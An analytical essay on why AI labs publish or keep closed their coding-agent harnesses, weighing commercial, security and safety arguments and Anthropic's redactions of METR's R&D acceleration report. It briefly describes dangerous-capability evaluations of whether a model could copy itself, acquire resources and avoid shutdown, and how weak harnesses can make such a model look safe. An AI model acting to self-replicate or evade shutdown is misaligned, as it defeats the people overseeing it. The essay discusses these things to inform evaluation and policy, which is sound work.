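OpenAI and DeepSeek publish their harnesses' source code, while Anthropic keeps Claude Code's closed. A company can have good reasons to keep code private even if the code wouldn't improve anyone else's agent, so Anthropic's choice doesn't necessarily mean that its code would help a competitor more. The labs' conduct suggests that they care much more about protecting model weights and research methods than harnesses.

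### What the labs have said and done

| Developer | Harness source code | Weights of its leading models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Closed | Closed |
| OpenAI | Published | Closed |
| Google | Published, but closed for the successor | Closed |
| DeepSeek | Published | Published |

OpenAI's public statements about Codex do little to explain why it published the harness. eWeek collected several of them. In May 2025, OpenAI called Codex CLI a "lightweight open-source coding agent". In October, it said it had trained GPT-5-Codex specifically for the open-source harness behind Codex CLI. In February 2026, it described the Codex app as built on the same open-source sandboxing.

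The October statement shows how a lab can publish its harness and still keep part of the benefit. Anyone can copy the harness that GPT-5-Codex learned to use, but the copy doesn't include the model's weights, which store what it learned.

eWeek infers that a lab with an open harness is betting on its model, its pace of development, its distribution and the community around its product. A lab with a closed harness, on this view, considers the harness one of its most valuable assets. The first inference is reasonable, since a company is unlikely to give away what it considers its main advantage. The second is weaker because it overlooks the other reasons for keeping code closed.

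DeepSeek already publishes the weights of its models, so it would have little reason to keep the software around them secret. It also earns money when customers use its models through its paid service, whichever harness they use, and it explains how to run them in Claude Code. InfoQ describes DeepSeek Harness as a runtime for building autonomous agents, which suits a company that wants other developers to build on its models. DeepSeek's remark that the model is "the soul of an agent" fits this strategy, but a company that sells access to models would say that anyway.

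Anthropic doesn't seem to have published a specific reason for keeping Claude Code closed. In 2023, before Claude Code existed, it said it rarely published research on AI capabilities because it wanted to avoid speeding up AI progress. A harness that makes models more capable could fall under the same policy. But Anthropic has since published detailed advice on caching, context resets, planning agents and prompts, and it offers Claude Code's tools and control loop as a software library. It probably would not have shared this much if its main goal were to stop competitors from learning how to build a good harness.

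### Other reasons to keep the code closed

Source code can reveal a company's plans. Axios reported that the Claude Code leak exposed unreleased features and internal data on model performance. A competitor could use this information to decide what to build next or when to announce it, even if none of the code improved its own agent. A lab can publish a harness without revealing all of this. OpenAI, for example, can develop features privately and send new prompts and settings to Codex when a model comes out.

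Security is another possible reason to keep a harness closed, but secrecy offers limited protection. According to eWeek, researchers at the security firm Check Point disclosed serious flaws in Claude Code in February 2026, a month before the leak. The flaws involved malicious settings in a project's files and ways around the user's consent. People with the source code can find such flaws more easily, whether to report or exploit them. Publication is therefore safest when the developer can fix flaws quickly and users install the updates.

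A leak can also damage a company's reputation. CPO Magazine thought the leak had probably done Anthropic serious damage because it came before the company's planned stock market listing and while Claude's popularity was surging. Claude had recently become the most downloaded free app in Apple's store, after Anthropic took a firm stance on military and surveillance uses. But this damage came from losing control of the code by accident, and OpenAI did not suffer it when it published Codex. Reputation therefore explains why Anthropic wanted to prevent a leak better than it explains why Anthropic kept the code closed.

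The most important commercial reason to keep a harness closed may be control of customers. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, puts Claude Code's annual recurring revenue at $2.5 billion and its share of AI coding in large companies at 54 percent. It considers Claude Code, rather than Claude's benchmark lead, Anthropic's main protection against competitors, partly because customers have built Claude Code into the systems that automatically test and release their software.

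Publishing Claude Code's source under a permissive licence would make it easier for a competitor to offer Anthropic's customers a nearly identical product with a different model. Alibaba did something similar with Gemini CLI within about four weeks of its release. Such a copy could take revenue from Anthropic even if it solved no more tasks than the competitor's existing agent. However, the competitor would not get Anthropic's contracts or sales team, and customers can already use the closed version of Claude Code with another company's model.

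Customers also care about the model inside the product. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and that its growth slowed to 45 percent over three months. He attributes the slowdown partly to a period when Claude was weaker relative to its competitors, after users disliked several Opus models and OpenAI's Astra impressed them. He also mentions concerns about data retention and claims that demand is seasonal. If he is right about the models, Claude Code's ability to keep customers depends partly on Anthropic continuing to release strong models.

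The same filing also indicates where Anthropic expects its advantage to come from. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's central business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and Anthropic says it will lose to its competitors if the plan fails. A company with that plan has to protect its methods for developing new models, and the harness it installs on customers' computers doesn't contain them.

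### Why evaluators need good harnesses

The safety debate over publishing harnesses began before Claude Code, among people who test whether models are dangerous. In *Safety evaluations and standards for AI*, Barnes describes early tests of whether a model could be induced to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, all without human help. The testers first had to build a harness, a small amount of code that turned the language model into an agent able to run programs.

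A weak harness can make a dangerous model look safe. In the Terminal-Bench comparison above, GPT-5 solved about a third of the tasks with mini-SWE-agent and about half with Codex CLI. If the test had measured hacking ability and the danger threshold had been 40 percent, an evaluator who had only the mini-SWE-agent result would have wrongly cleared the model.

Publishing good harnesses helps evaluators avoid this mistake. It also lets them repeat each other's tests and check whether a low score came from the model or from faulty software. They don't always need a commercial product's source code, because they can run a closed product as it is. Source code matters when they want to remove a safeguard, change a time limit or find out why an attempt failed.

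### Christiano's argument for sharing

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) that sharing information about what AI systems can do, especially about language-model agents, significantly reduces the risks from powerful AI. He accepts that it may also attract more investment or make that investment more effective.

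The information he has in mind includes test tasks, evaluation frameworks, results, and descriptions of agents' strengths and weaknesses. It also includes details of an agent's design that may slightly improve on the best existing agents, if those details are hard to separate from the results. This would cover the harness an evaluator used in a test. It doesn't clearly cover the full source code of a leading product, since an outsider could understand a test result without most of that code.

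Christiano argues that a shared understanding of AI capabilities is valuable because companies and governments are more likely to prepare for a risk they can see coming. He also argues that faster progress on agents may do little harm, and might even help.

Christiano was tentatively in favour of faster progress on agents for two reasons, though he did not recommend pursuing it as a way to improve safety. First, an agent that divides its work into steps people can read is easier to supervise than a system that learns to do the whole job internally. Second, if developers neglect agents for years, a lot of ability remains untapped in existing models. Developers may then unlock it very quickly once the commercial incentives grow, leaving society less time to respond than if progress had been gradual.

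A commenter on *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* agreed that sharing such information was probably good overall but disagreed that better agents would improve safety. The commenter expected developers to train models on whole tasks with reinforcement learning. Models would then do much of the work that agent software did at the time, leaving people with fewer readable steps to inspect.

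Later developments partly support the commenter. Developers now train models inside harnesses, and newer models do some of what harnesses used to do. But agents still act through commands and tool calls that people can read, so training has not removed this form of oversight altogether.

Either part of Christiano's argument could be enough to justify sharing, which makes the disagreement less important. Someone who thinks faster progress on agents is harmful can still favour publishing evaluation results if they think the better understanding outweighs the harm.

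A more serious objection is that knowing about a danger helps only if someone acts on it. If companies see that a model has dangerous abilities and continue anyway, publishing the evidence may speed up development without making anyone safer. Even without any code, competitors can learn from a good result which research direction works and use that result to persuade investors to fund it.

The argument about untapped ability is also weaker now for routine coding. Competent harnesses differ by only a few points with a strong model, so a closed commercial harness is unlikely to get much better performance from a model than public ones do. The largest surprises have come from new ways of using a model, such as the loop that raised public models from well under half marks to five of six Olympiad problems. Researchers published that loop, so everyone could see early on what the models could do.

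### Competition and misuse

The main safety argument against publishing a harness is that it can speed up a race between developers. Competitors who get a better harness may catch up faster, and the leader may respond by spending less time on testing. The risk depends on how much the harness helps. For a company that already has a competent coding agent, a few benchmark points from another harness would add little to the competitive pressure that new models already create. A newcomer could gain more, but several good harnesses are already available for free.

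The other argument is that a better harness could make every existing copy of an open-weight model more dangerous. A company that runs its own model can close an attacker's account or change the model's safeguards, but it can't do either after the attacker has downloaded the weights. In one of the tuning experiments described earlier, a harness built for Gemma-4-31B raised that model's success rate on security tasks by 32.2 points.

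However, the researchers in that experiment tuned the harness automatically and did not need a leading lab's code. Attackers can also use Codex, OpenCode or another public harness. Withholding Claude Code's source therefore offers limited protection against misuse of open-weight models.

The case for secrecy is stronger for specialised harnesses. An evaluator testing whether a model can break into computers needs a harness that gets the best possible attacks out of it, which would also be useful to a criminal. The evaluator could publish the score and a general description of the method, and give the code only to people who need to check the test. This would preserve most of the public warning that Christiano wants, although fewer outsiders could find mistakes in the measurement.

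### What the labs guard most closely

Labs protect model weights more strictly than harness code. In May 2025, Anthropic adopted stricter security for its most capable models, mainly to make their weights harder to steal. Anthropic installs a compiled copy of Claude Code on customers' computers, but only Anthropic and its cloud partners control Claude's weights. The difference is greater at OpenAI, which lets anyone copy the Codex harness but not the leading models that run in it.

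Labs also guard their research methods closely. In 2026, Anthropic let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examine how much AI was speeding up its research. The METR team, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, worked there from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

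METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so readers can't check it. Anthropic told them it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

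People raise the same concern about publishing a harness, but the redacted information seems to be of a different kind. Bot Mutiny lists the categories that METR could not describe publicly: important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. According to a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR had seen data on pre-training, reinforcement learning, the computing power used for each, and the scores of unreleased models. These categories concern how Anthropic develops its models and how fast they improve.

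Nothing in them shows that Anthropic removed harness code. Some of the redacted material could concern the agents that Anthropic's researchers use, since the assessment was about AI's contribution to research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that one researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement. With AI's help, they now try far more ideas. Agents that do such work need a harness, but it could be ordinary Claude Code, an internal version or something else.

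A competitor would probably gain much more from Anthropic's research methods than from its commercial harness. Anyone can install Claude Code, give it tasks and compare it with other harnesses. Outsiders can't do this with a training method that Anthropic uses only internally. A better training method can also improve every later model, whereas the benefit of a harness feature often shrinks as models learn to work without it.

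Secrecy about research also harms the public more than secrecy about harnesses. Researchers can measure Claude Code's resolve rate without its source code, but they can't measure the pace of Anthropic's unreleased work without the company's internal data. In an example Brinsa gives from August 2026, Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly but had not yet doubled the pace. Anthropic was less certain in a confidential version of the report, and METR later calculated from that version's figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

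Labs can sometimes publish a measurement without revealing the method behind it. In November 2026, OpenAI published how its pretraining loss had changed since GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before developers train it to be an assistant or an agent. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that labs use this loss to set limits they would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

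Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with its own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), noting that labs rarely share such data. These curves show competitors how fast the two companies are improving, but not how to achieve the same loss. They are also of limited use for judging agents, because pretraining loss does not capture what a model learns later through reinforcement learning.

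### Commercial and safety reasons for the redactions

Anthropic gave both commercial and safety reasons for the METR redactions. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's scaling policy, acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check. According to Brinsa, who cites the Associated Press, he defended the redactions by saying that the information had commercial value and that competitors could use it to speed up their own research.

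The two reasons are hard to separate because keeping a secret can both protect Anthropic's lead and slow down a dangerous race. Anthropic's legal form allows it to act for both reasons. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

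Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for METR's full report in late November. Pip White, Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December in a letter titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). She calls the redacted information highly commercially sensitive and says it could speed up other developers. She accepts that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify and describes this as a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

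Byrne replied by letter the same day. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026), he accepts that there is a case for not publishing the material but asks for a confidential copy by 11 December. He writes that Anthropic's reasoning reinforces concerns that AI companies are putting competition ahead of public safety.

A confidential copy would let the committee examine the evidence without giving it to Anthropic's competitors, as long as nobody leaked it. This arrangement is compatible with either a commercial or a safety motive for secrecy. Anthropic has already accepted a similar one with METR, whose staff saw the evidence but could not publish it.
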